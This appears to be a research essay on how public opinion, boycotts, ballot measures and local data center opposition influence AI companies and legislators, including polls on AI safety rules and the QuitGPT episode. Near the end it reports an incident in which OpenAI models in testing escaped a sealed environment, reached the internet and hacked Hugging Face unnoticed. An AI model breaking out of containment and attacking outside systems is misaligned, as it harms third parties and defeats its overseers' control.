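Anderson and colleagues tried to estimate how much support Initiative 1631 lost because voters faced a real decision rather than a hypothetical one. During the 2018 campaign, they surveyed 3,000 people across the country. The measure was hypothetical for people in other states, while people in Washington had lived through two campaigns and were about to vote. After adjusting for ideology and demographics, support was 20 points lower in Washington than elsewhere. There was no such gap on eleven other environmental policies, so Washingtonians weren't simply less supportive of environmental policy in general.

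They call the 20 points a campaign effect, which covers everything that happens when a measure is on the ballot, including advertisements, news stories, arguments with neighbors and a closer look at the cost. They estimate that cost at an average of $266 per person per year. Judging from how precincts voted, the average voter put little value on what the money would buy. Voters seem not to have believed that the 2016 measure's tax cuts would make up for higher energy prices, and they weren't very interested in the 2018 measure's green projects.

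The price seems to have reduced support for the measures nearly everywhere, but it doesn't explain which places voted yes. Ideology explained about 90% of the differences in the vote between precincts. Liberal precincts voted yes in large numbers despite the cost, and conservative ones would mostly have voted no anyway. Anderson and colleagues forecast that the 2018 measure would have failed in every other state except Vermont, where they predicted 50.2% in favor but citizens can't put initiatives on the ballot.

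Others blame money for the 2018 defeat. Scientific American reports that oil interests spent roughly $30 million against a measure that had the support of the governor, Microsoft, Bill Gates, and many environmental, labor and minority groups. The Sightline Institute (2018), a regional think tank, points out that no Washington initiative had ever passed against so much spending. The money surely mattered, but the 2016 tax lost by more, even though its opponents spent far less. Anderson and colleagues list $3.2 million in spending for that measure and $1.4 million against it. Sightline gives almost the reverse, so one of them may have swapped the two sides, but both show far less spending than in 2018.

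Environmentalists and Democrats were divided over the 2016 measure, which hurt its chances. Each defeat therefore has a separate explanation, but both measures would have raised energy prices. Sightline also notes that initiatives involving taxes usually lose in Washington, as one would expect if people support a cause until they learn what it would cost them.

California's privacy vote suggests that the price doesn't explain the whole 20-point drop. Support for Proposition 24 fell by a similar amount before the vote, although the measure had almost no paid opposition and taxed nobody. Measures can lose a lot of support just because a real vote is approaching. But the local data center votes of 2026 closely matched the polls, so support doesn't always fall.

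### Would AI rules cost as much?

An AI safety rule might cost people much less than a carbon tax. Suppose a law required OpenAI to spend $500 million a year on testing, and the company passed the full cost on to its roughly 50 million paying customers. Each would pay about $10 a year, compared with the $266 that Washington voters faced. About half of American adults don't use chatbots and would pay nothing directly, whereas nearly everyone buys electricity or gasoline.

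Stricter rules would impose larger losses, but ones that are harder to see. If a law delayed a new model by a year, people would go without whatever it might have done for them, from better software to faster medical research. Voters may not notice the loss of a product that doesn't exist yet, which helps supporters of regulation. But it also lets opponents describe the loss however they like, and in the United States they usually describe it as falling behind China.

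Ideology could also matter less for AI than it did for carbon. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. No carbon tax has ever had that much support among Republicans. The institute favors such standards and used an opt-in panel, so its figures may be too high, but other polls have also found support in both parties. A real campaign could still divide the parties.

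### Polls that attach a cost

Few surveys seem to state a dollar cost for AI regulation. Polls that mention a tradeoff mostly ask whether people would accept slower development or a weaker position against China, which are much vaguer than a monthly bill.

Few Americans say they would put faster AI development ahead of safety rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that in a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. In September 2026, 86% supported independent safety standards in response to a similar Quinnipiac question. Gallup's wording probably raised support, because "maintain" suggests that the rules already exist, and in the gift card experiments on privacy, people valued protection more when they thought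 they had it. The question also combined AI safety with data security, and data security may be the more popular of the two.

In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both the rules and a US lead in AI. Those people have to choose between the two when they are asked about China.

| Cost or rival goal in the question | Poll | For rules or caution | For the alternative |
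|---|---|---|---|
| Slower development | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 86% | 9% |
| Slower development | Vigers and Lall, 2025 | 80% | 9% |
| Staying ahead of countries like China | Balara, December 2025 | About 80% | About 20% |
| Perhaps losing the lead to China | Swartz, April 2026 | A majority | A minority |
| The threat of China becoming the leader | America's New Majority Project, undated | 50% | 33% |
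| Perhaps falling behind other countries | Goddard, September 2026 | Split | Split |

In a Fox News poll described by Balara (2025), 80% of respondents favored caution. This is less impressive than it looks, because they chose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, without being told that being careful would mean losing the lead. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on a survey of 2,702 registered voters that included this tradeoff. A majority still preferred stricter rules, and even among Republicans, more favored them than opposed them.

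A Politico poll five months later found less willingness to accept that tradeoff. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. People who see the danger but won't accept second place either consider the chance very small or fear that China would build the dangerous version anyway. The second reason is understandable, since a person can want AI slowed down everywhere and still think it pointless for one country to slow down alone.

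Only one of these polls measured the same people's views before and after they considered China. The America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33% after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, though half still wanted limits. The poll is undated and seems to be from 2024 or earlier, and the group had its own position on the issue. Still, it is the most direct estimate of how many people the China argument persuades.

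Across the other polls, support for caution seems to fall from more than 80% when the tradeoff is slower development to roughly 50% when it is possibly losing to China. Part of that drop must come from differences in wording and in who answered. Respondents also heard only one side's argument about the downside of caution. In a real campaign, supporters of regulation would say that testing doesn't have to slow anyone down.

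China may matter less to people when they aren't thinking about a trade-off. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 43% consider it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% consider it not too or not at all important. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly less than half of adults rated competing with China as highly important for the government, far fewer than said the same about keeping AI under human control. An opponent of regulation would have to keep reminding voters about China, which a president who often mentions it could easily do.

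### Choosing between rules

Some surveys make people choose between whole policies, which comes closer to what a legislature does. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for national security testing to 78% for mandatory standards. Most of its questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it, which is fairer than simply asking whether people want safety. But the range doesn't measure how much the objections reduced support, because people were judging different policies as well as different arguments. People can also ignore an objection on a screen much more easily than $30 million of advertising.

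In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for governing AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Proposals that put safety first were chosen 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Because many pairs had the same aim, this implies that people chose safety about 60% of the time when one proposal put safety first and the other put innovation first.

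A 60–40 preference is far weaker than Gallup's 80% to 9%. The questions differ, since an innovation-first proposal in this experiment was still a form of regulation, and some respondents in any online survey click without reading. But a legislator who expects nine in ten voters to care strongly about safety would be surprised by how often respondents gave it up for something else they liked, even though neither proposal cost them anything.

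The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, more modest in India, and too small in China to distinguish from chance. It was also stronger among people who thought AI was riskier or expected it to affect them personally, so worry predicts which rules people say they prefer. Highly educated people with high incomes and professional jobs leaned less toward safety than others, which may matter if legislators listen to them more.

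People also seem to prefer mandatory safety standards for AI to a stricter temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 63% chose the ban when the only alternative was no regulation, but when the alternative was mandatory standards, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. Young adults were less supportive even of testing rules, with half of those under 35 preferring required government review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. They may also have more to lose from a delay, if ChatGPT's users do skew young.

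Worry about jobs has similar limits. In the petition experiment, two-thirds of the control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The pessimistic speech raised demand for government action by almost seven points, but it raised support for taxing firms that use robots by much less. Most Americans expect AI to eliminate jobs, but the voters in Jain's poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already the most exposed to AI.

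## Do developers and lawmakers respond?

Cancelled subscriptions and lost votes put pressure on developers only if they lead a company or legislator to change course. That is harder to establish than the behavior itself, because companies and legislators usually have several reasons for what they do. Boycotts of other kinds of companies provide useful evidence, since researchers have studied enough of them to see when companies give in.

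### How companies answer boycotts

Brayden King, who teaches management at Northwestern University, wanted to know why boycotts lead to change if consumers mostly keep shopping. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," he says in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* Some people who denounce a company keep buying from it out of habit, and others, like the animal rights activists who boycott KFC, were never its customers. The Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* describes similar results from Danye Wang, who examined foot traffic and card payments at more than 500 firms between 2018 and 2020. She found that consumer campaigns rarely work and that stockholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power.

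King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, looked for damage from boycotts in share prices and press coverage. His assistants searched five national newspapers and found 133 boycotts of corporations in the United States from 1990 to 2005. These had 189 targets, 177 of which had enough data to analyze. King compared each target's share price on the day of the announcement and the day after with the price he would have expected given the wider market. On average, the price fell 0.46% below its expected level. That would be $460 million for a company worth $100 billion, though share prices often move by more than that for no obvious reason.

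Share price losses grew when newspapers kept writing about a boycott. Each earlier article worsened the share price reaction to the next day of coverage by about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) simplified this to a drop of nearly 1% for every day of national coverage, which overstates the effect. In King's model, a typical further day of coverage was associated with a rise of 0.37%, and losses came only after repeated stories.

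About a quarter of the boycotts that reach national newspapers win some concession. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got heavy coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined. In 1997, for example, a Latino media group boycotted Disney over its record of hiring Latino executives. Disney's sales stayed strong, but the story ran in all five newspapers in the study and the share price fell 3.48% below its expected level. Disney eventually promised to promote eight Latinos to top positions.

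The overall success rate for boycotts is probably below one in four, because the sample leaves out boycotts that newspapers ignored. Reporters may also write more about disputes that already look serious, in which case some of the apparent effect of coverage is really due to the grievance. And the sample ends in 2005, before most companies had to deal with outrage on social media. By 2017, King thought that companies might do better to "wait it out", since there were too many boycotts for the public to pay attention to any of them for long.

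Boycotted companies can also respond by advertising their good deeds, which McDonnell and King say protects their image without acknowledging the complaint. Another response is more relevant to QuitGPT, which began over political donations. *Blacklisted Benefactors* reports that boycotts led to significant cuts in the targets' campaign contributions, and that politicians refunded a larger share of those contributions. But that research covers companies' contributions, whereas Greg Brockman and his wife gave their own money.

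### What OpenAI changed

King's research suggests that large, famous companies in widely covered stories are the most exposed targets, and OpenAI was one. QuitGPT was a loose group, and in King's data informal groups got much less follow-up coverage than established organizations. However, QuitGPT held a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters and had support from the actor Mark Ruffalo, and King found that demonstrations and celebrity endorsements both bring more coverage.

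OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on Friday, February 27, 2026. By Monday, Sam Altman had told employees that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman approached Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to rework the contract. The table compares the terms OpenAI published on Saturday with those it announced on Monday, both from OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

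| Subject | Terms published February 28 | Terms announced March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with data bought from brokers |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No exclusion | Any services would need a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
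| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change |

The improvement in the surveillance terms could matter. The first version covered only "private information", which Axios points out would have left the military free to use location records, browsing histories and financial data that anyone can buy. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new language a significant improvement but noted that it didn't address autonomous weapons. The weapons clause forbids only what the law or the Pentagon's own policy already forbids. OpenAI says the contract fixes those policies as they stood when it was signed, and that its models can't be used in fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud.

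Outsiders can't check most of this. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof that the contract upheld OpenAI's limits. In September, a dispute arose over a contract document that the outlet had obtained through a lawsuit. In it, the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely refuse a military command. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it had rejected the clause. A related document was signed on February 6, three weeks before the backlash, so even if OpenAI's account is wrong, the clause wouldn't show that the company ignored public anger.

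The backlash as a whole probably caused the changes, judging by the timing. Altman asked for new terms within three days, and he explained that he wanted to be especially clear about surveillance because "there was so much focus on this". But the customer boycott was only part of the backlash. Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and Nolan reports that one of the company's researchers, Aidan McLaughlin, said publicly that he didn't think the deal "was worth it". Skilled researchers are hard to replace and can move to a rival, so a company could easily fear losing fifty of them more than losing 50,000 subscribers. Lawyers and journalists were also scrutinizing the contract that weekend.

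The concession was also easy to make. Pentagon officials were saying publicly that they had no intention of spying on Americans, so writing this into the contract took away nothing they admitted to wanting. The terms on weapons did not change, and a stricter limit there might have lost OpenAI the deal.

Lost revenue doesn't explain much. The contract that the Pentagon was expanding was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The cancellations that QuitGPT's organizers claim would cost OpenAI about half that. Both sums are tiny compared with the roughly $10 billion OpenAI took in during the third quarter of 2026. King's account, in which companies give in to protect their reputation, fits the episode better than one based on sales.

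QuitGPT wanted much more than OpenAI gave. Besides an end to the executives' political donations, the organizers demand in *Raving Against the Machine* that the company refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons, and that it provide proof. They count Altman's admission of a mistake as an achievement, but he regretted the rush and how the deal looked, and didn't say that OpenAI should have turned it down.

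OpenAI has since moved further into defense. On November 2, it announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, Secretary of the Army until September, as a counselor on national security. In *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026), Gwanhoo Lee of American University said the hire continued a trend. The company had put a retired general on its board in June 2024 and formed a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril later that year. So the backlash changed some terms of one contract, but there's no sign that it changed the company's strategy.

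### Data centers that opponents stopped

Opponents of data centers have achieved more. Several organizations count the projects that local opposition has stopped, but they count different things.

| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancellations after local opposition | At least 25, up from 6 in 2024 and 2 in 2023 |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Projects blocked or delayed | At least 48, worth $156 billion |
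| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Projects blocked or delayed | At least 75, worth about $130 billion |
| Carbon Direct | January 2024–May 2026 | AI projects canceled, withdrawn or stalled | 46, worth $137–172 billion |

Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* gives the narrowest figures, from Heatmap Pro, which counted 25 cancellations. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* reports that nearly 100 projects faced some opposition in 2025. If those include the 25 cancelled projects, opponents stopped roughly one contested project in four.

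Data Center Watch's totals are larger partly because they include delays. A project that loses six months to a lawsuit and then opens counts the same as one that a council blocked. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) doesn't separate delayed projects from blocked ones in its public summary or explain the criteria for attributing a delay to opposition. The dollar totals in Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* leave out projects whose value isn't public. They may also overstate spending, because an announced value is what a developer hoped to spend over many years and may never have spent.

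*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), from the consultancy Carbon Direct, has the clearest method. Gutierrez included a project only if it had at least 100 megawatts of announced load or its developer said it was for AI, and only if opposition had led directly to an official refusal, a political reversal or a stall. The count excludes projects that failed because they couldn't get a grid connection. Gutierrez doesn't claim to have found every case and used Data Center Watch as a source, so the two aren't independent. The report's summary says that opponents caused the "cancellation" of more than $170 billion in investment, but that figure is the top of the report's range and includes projects that have only stalled.

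Even so, this is the best evidence in the AI debate that public opposition changes what companies do. When a council votes down a rezoning after hearing from angry residents, and the developer then withdraws, the cause is fairly clear. Each case still has to be judged individually, because a developer with weak finances may blame local opposition for its withdrawal.

Stopping a site does not necessarily reduce the amount of computing that AI developers get, because a developer can try another county. In October 2025, Microsoft said it was dropping a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, because of community feedback and would look for another one in the area. Gutierrez's criteria do not exclude a project from the count if its developer later builds the same thing elsewhere. The projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, while BloombergNEF expects American data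 centers to need 106 gigawatts by 2035.

Some developers build despite local opposition. Fortune (2026) reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and construction began weeks later. Gutierrez found that the communities that won were close to the national average, though slightly whiter and with modestly higher incomes. Poorer communities with more non-white residents were almost entirely missing, so the winners don't represent all the communities that object. Opposition may therefore be pushing some data centers toward people with less power to refuse them, although a list of successful campaigns can't show where the data centers were eventually built.

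### Whose opinions become law

Local councils deal with one site at a time and hear from its neighbors in person. Public pressure on state and federal officials is weaker, and political scientists disagree about how much legislators respond to it.

The best-known study is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics*, published in 2014. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a specific change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They then compared the influence of people with middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and major interest groups. Middle-income opinion seemed to predict policy quite well on its own, but its effect was close to zero once they included the other two, whose effects remained substantial. The system also favored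 the status quo, since changes that 80% of the public wanted happened only about 43% of the time.

The main rebuttal is that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich had a small advantage, getting their way 53% of the time to the middle class's 47%. Gilens and Page would answer that the middle class can get what it wants because the rich happen to agree, without having any influence itself. Both sides can be right, since the rebuttal is about how often each group gets the policies it wants, while Gilens and Page are asking whose preferences cause those policies.

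For AI, it matters whether affluent Americans and organized groups want something different from everyone else. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, highly educated people with high incomes leaned less toward safety, but they did not necessarily oppose it. If most of them also favor safety rules, the larger obstacles are the advantage of the status quo and the industry's lobbying.

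Research on state policy bears more directly on the laws that have passed. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion and policy on 39 issues. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, yet policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. It matched more often on prominent issues. Few voters rank AI first, so this finding suggests that legislators have considerable freedom to ignore the majority on it.

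### The AI laws so far

Three large states have nevertheless passed laws on the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

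All three laws move in the direction that most people say they want, but that is weak evidence that public opinion produced them. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stronger safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Pew's measure of public concern barely changed in between, while the new bill dropped the parts that developers disliked most, including liability for catastrophic harm. It also drew on a report from experts Newsom had appointed, and Anthropic endorsed it. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York also negotiated a weaker bill before signing it, bringing it closer to California's law and cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

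Public concern may have kept the subject under discussion after the veto, and it surely made signing a bill politically safer. But neither governor faced anything like the ballot initiative that forced California's legislature to pass its privacy law in a week. The leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the laws largely required them to continue. Illinois's audits go further, but the industry's position had also shifted. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had begun to support tougher state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models.

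It isn't clear why OpenAI shifted. Brad Carson, who helps lead the pro-regulation network Public First, said pressure from his side's political groups had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and a technology lobbyist quoted in the same article accused Carson's camp of spinning a defeat, since the candidate it backed in Manhattan had just lost. Even if Carson is right, distancing itself from a political group isn't the same as supporting new rules. Politico also notes that the White House had become more interested in regulating frontier models since the previous November. A company that expects rules anyway does better to help write them. It may also prefer three similar state laws to thirty different ones.

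Congress has produced proposals but no law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three as of early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and Schiff's would require approval before release. Only the discussion draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and it has one Republican backer. Introducing a bill is easy, so the proposals show that some members think AI safety is worth their time, but not that they are yielding to voters. A year of AI-assisted cyberattacks and warnings from developers could explain their interest just as well.

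Congress has also refused to do something that the public opposed. In 2025, Republican leaders twice tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the first attempt from a budget bill, and the second never made it into that year's defense bill. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It* cites a November 2025 YouGov poll in which 57% opposed the second attempt and 19% supported it. Congress may not have been responding to public opinion, though, because governors and attorneys general from both parties had lobbied hard to keep their own powers, and they are much better organized than the 57%. President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

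Two governors offer a clearer example, though it concerns data centers rather than AI safety. Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centers as the November election approached. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, saw this as a sign of mounting public resistance, but Mills reports that Mamo hadn't seen either governor's internal polling. The timing supports Mamo's view, since both men, from different parties, were on the ballot and had reason to fear that voters would blame them for electricity bills. They may also have changed their minds on the merits, as forecasts of the strain on the grid got worse. A better test would compare them with governors in similar states who weren't up for election, but nobody seems to have done this.

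### What pushes the other way

Lawmakers and executives who take public worry seriously still have to weigh it against other pressures, most obviously money. According to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion in combined capital spending for 2026. Much of that goes into data centers, which bring states construction jobs and tax revenue and give governors new projects to take credit for. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* counts 833 opposition groups in 49 states, but these groups can't offer states the same economic benefits.

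The industry also spends on politics, and for a while the threat of that spending may have mattered more than the ads. In 2025, Leading the Future promised to oppose politicians who obstructed AI. But its attack on the sponsor of the RAISE Act drew even more money from the other side, and a person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale. If legislators believe this, they have less reason than a year ago to fear supporting regulation, whatever the public thinks.

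Investors could push developers to heed public concern or to ignore it. OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore needs continued funding from investors, who are paying for growth, and slowing down to reassure the public would put that funding at risk. But King found that investors also dislike long-running bad publicity, so they might put pressure on OpenAI if a scandal lasted for months, even if its customers stayed.

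Many executives and officials sincerely believe that competition with China is a reason to resist public pressure. OpenAI defended the Pentagon deal by saying that the military needs strong models because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. Leading the Future aimed its founding threat partly at candidates whose policies it said would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A legislator who accepts this argument can agree with voters that AI is dangerous and still vote against slowing it down.

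## What this means for strategies that rely on public pressure

Groups that want safer AI disagree about what stops public worry from turning into pressure on developers. Some think too few people know about the danger, so they try to inform more people. Others assume people already worry enough, so they give them something to cancel, sign or vote for. Still others go directly to legislators, judges or AI company employees and hardly need the public.

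### Raising awareness of catastrophic risk

PauseAI organizes protests against the race to build more powerful AI. In *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI says it wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Future of Life Institute, an older nonprofit, published a statement in 2025 calling for a similar prohibition and lists about 134,000 signatures. ControlAI has stated the assumption behind its work: "the bottleneck right now is lack of awareness."

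Telling people about the danger can change what they believe. At a public talk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk that unimpeded AI development would wipe out humanity or do comparably permanent damage rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But people who attend a talk on AI risk aren't typical, and the survey measured their beliefs, not what they did afterwards.

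Reaching people isn't very hard if a group pays for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million.

In Jain's poll, a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't rank it among their top two issues. These voters already believe AI is dangerous, so something other than ignorance keeps them from making it a priority. ControlAI's diagnosis probably fits lawmakers better than it fits voters, since many lawmakers have never had a briefing.

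PauseAI's largest protest drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post by a technology founder. The post contrasts this with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data center project. The comparison isn't fair, since signing a petition takes much less time than marching. The Future of Life Institute's statement is a closer match for the petition, and it collected far more signatures, 134,000. But because those signers are spread around the world, they don't threaten any particular politician the way 1,800 signers in one small town can threaten its council.

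### What the message test measured

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find which messages about AI were most likely to get people to do something like sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest.

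Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it was the weakest theme "across all demographics" is a slight overstatement.

People in the test compared messages, but none of them signed anything or contacted anyone. Their choices are at best a guess about what would move them. That is weaker evidence than a promise to sign, and in the petition experiment in three countries, only about 7% of those who promised to sign did so. The method also ranks the six themes, so one had to come last even if all six would have moved people about equally. Focus groups cast doubt on the top-ranked theme, jobs. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

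Messages about weapons of mass destruction also describe a catastrophe, but they did better than messages about inequality and mental health, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People may be put off less by the size of a disaster than by not being able to picture how it would happen.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a British trial in which Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about AI harms in March 2026 and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job loss scored 58 and human extinction 14. (The scale seems to set the top harm at 100, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% would act.) More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't break that figure down by harm, so it doesn't show whether people who read about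 extinction signed less often.

Extinction ranked last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries, so the finding is probably right for the average person. The results differ on jobs, which ranked first in one study and well behind the environment in the other. They also provide little evidence about how to recruit activists. A message that interests almost no one but persuades one person in a thousand to volunteer every weekend could build a stronger organization than one that most people find quite compelling.

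### Everyday harms or catastrophe?

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigns should start with harms people already recognize. They argue that legislators will defy the industry only when voters care, and that voters care about their children and their work. Rules that would prevent a chatbot from encouraging a teenager's suicide, such as safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, could also reduce catastrophic risk. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says the climate movement did something similar by tying immediate harms such as traffic pollution to a long-term danger.

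The forum post also cites Britain's Online Safety Act. After a girl named Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The law that followed covers far more than self-harm, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but Parliament refused. The post argues that public support for child safety kept the law in force long enough to be expanded, and that AI rules will need the same kind of support to withstand lobbying.

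Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a mass movement would backfire. In Leicht's view, it would have to recruit people with many different grievances, and lawmakers would then pass whatever rule satisfied these people most easily. A movement also commits itself to simple demands, while the right policy on catastrophic risk keeps changing. Leicht's example is a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which would be unworkable now. Members also can't see whether they are winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, could count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits.

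Leicht also worries that funded campaigns could discredit support that already exists. When the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, senators believed the opposition was spontaneous. They might have ignored the phone calls if they could have traced them to a funded campaign. Leicht prefers narrow groups such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

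A campaign by YouTube creators shows the kind of coalition that worries Leicht. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks people to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown. One creator signed because AI models had escaped a test and hacked a company, another "to protect the environment", and a third to fight misinformation. A law requiring labels on fake videos might fully satisfy the third creator without slowing AI development.

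The data center votes also support Leicht's argument. They were the clearest display of public anger about AI in 2026, and they produced zoning rules and construction bans but no safety tests.

A July 2026 incident helps show which rules aimed at everyday harms would also cover catastrophic ones. OpenAI models in internal testing broke out of a sealed environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff hadn't directed this and didn't notice for several days. A rule requiring child safety tests before a chatbot's release wouldn't have applied, because OpenAI was still testing the models. Age limits wouldn't have helped either, but broad rules on liability, incident reporting and whistleblowers could have covered the incident.

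The dispute is therefore about who writes the rules and how broad they are. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that campaigns on everyday harms could get no further than age restrictions or symbolic bans. Leicht's objection is strong against a movement that picks its own demands, but weaker if experts draft a bill covering all serious harm and parents' groups help pass it. Some groups are already trying to work this way. Unions, Christian leaders and family organizations signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. The institute also signed a letter about workers' rights, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

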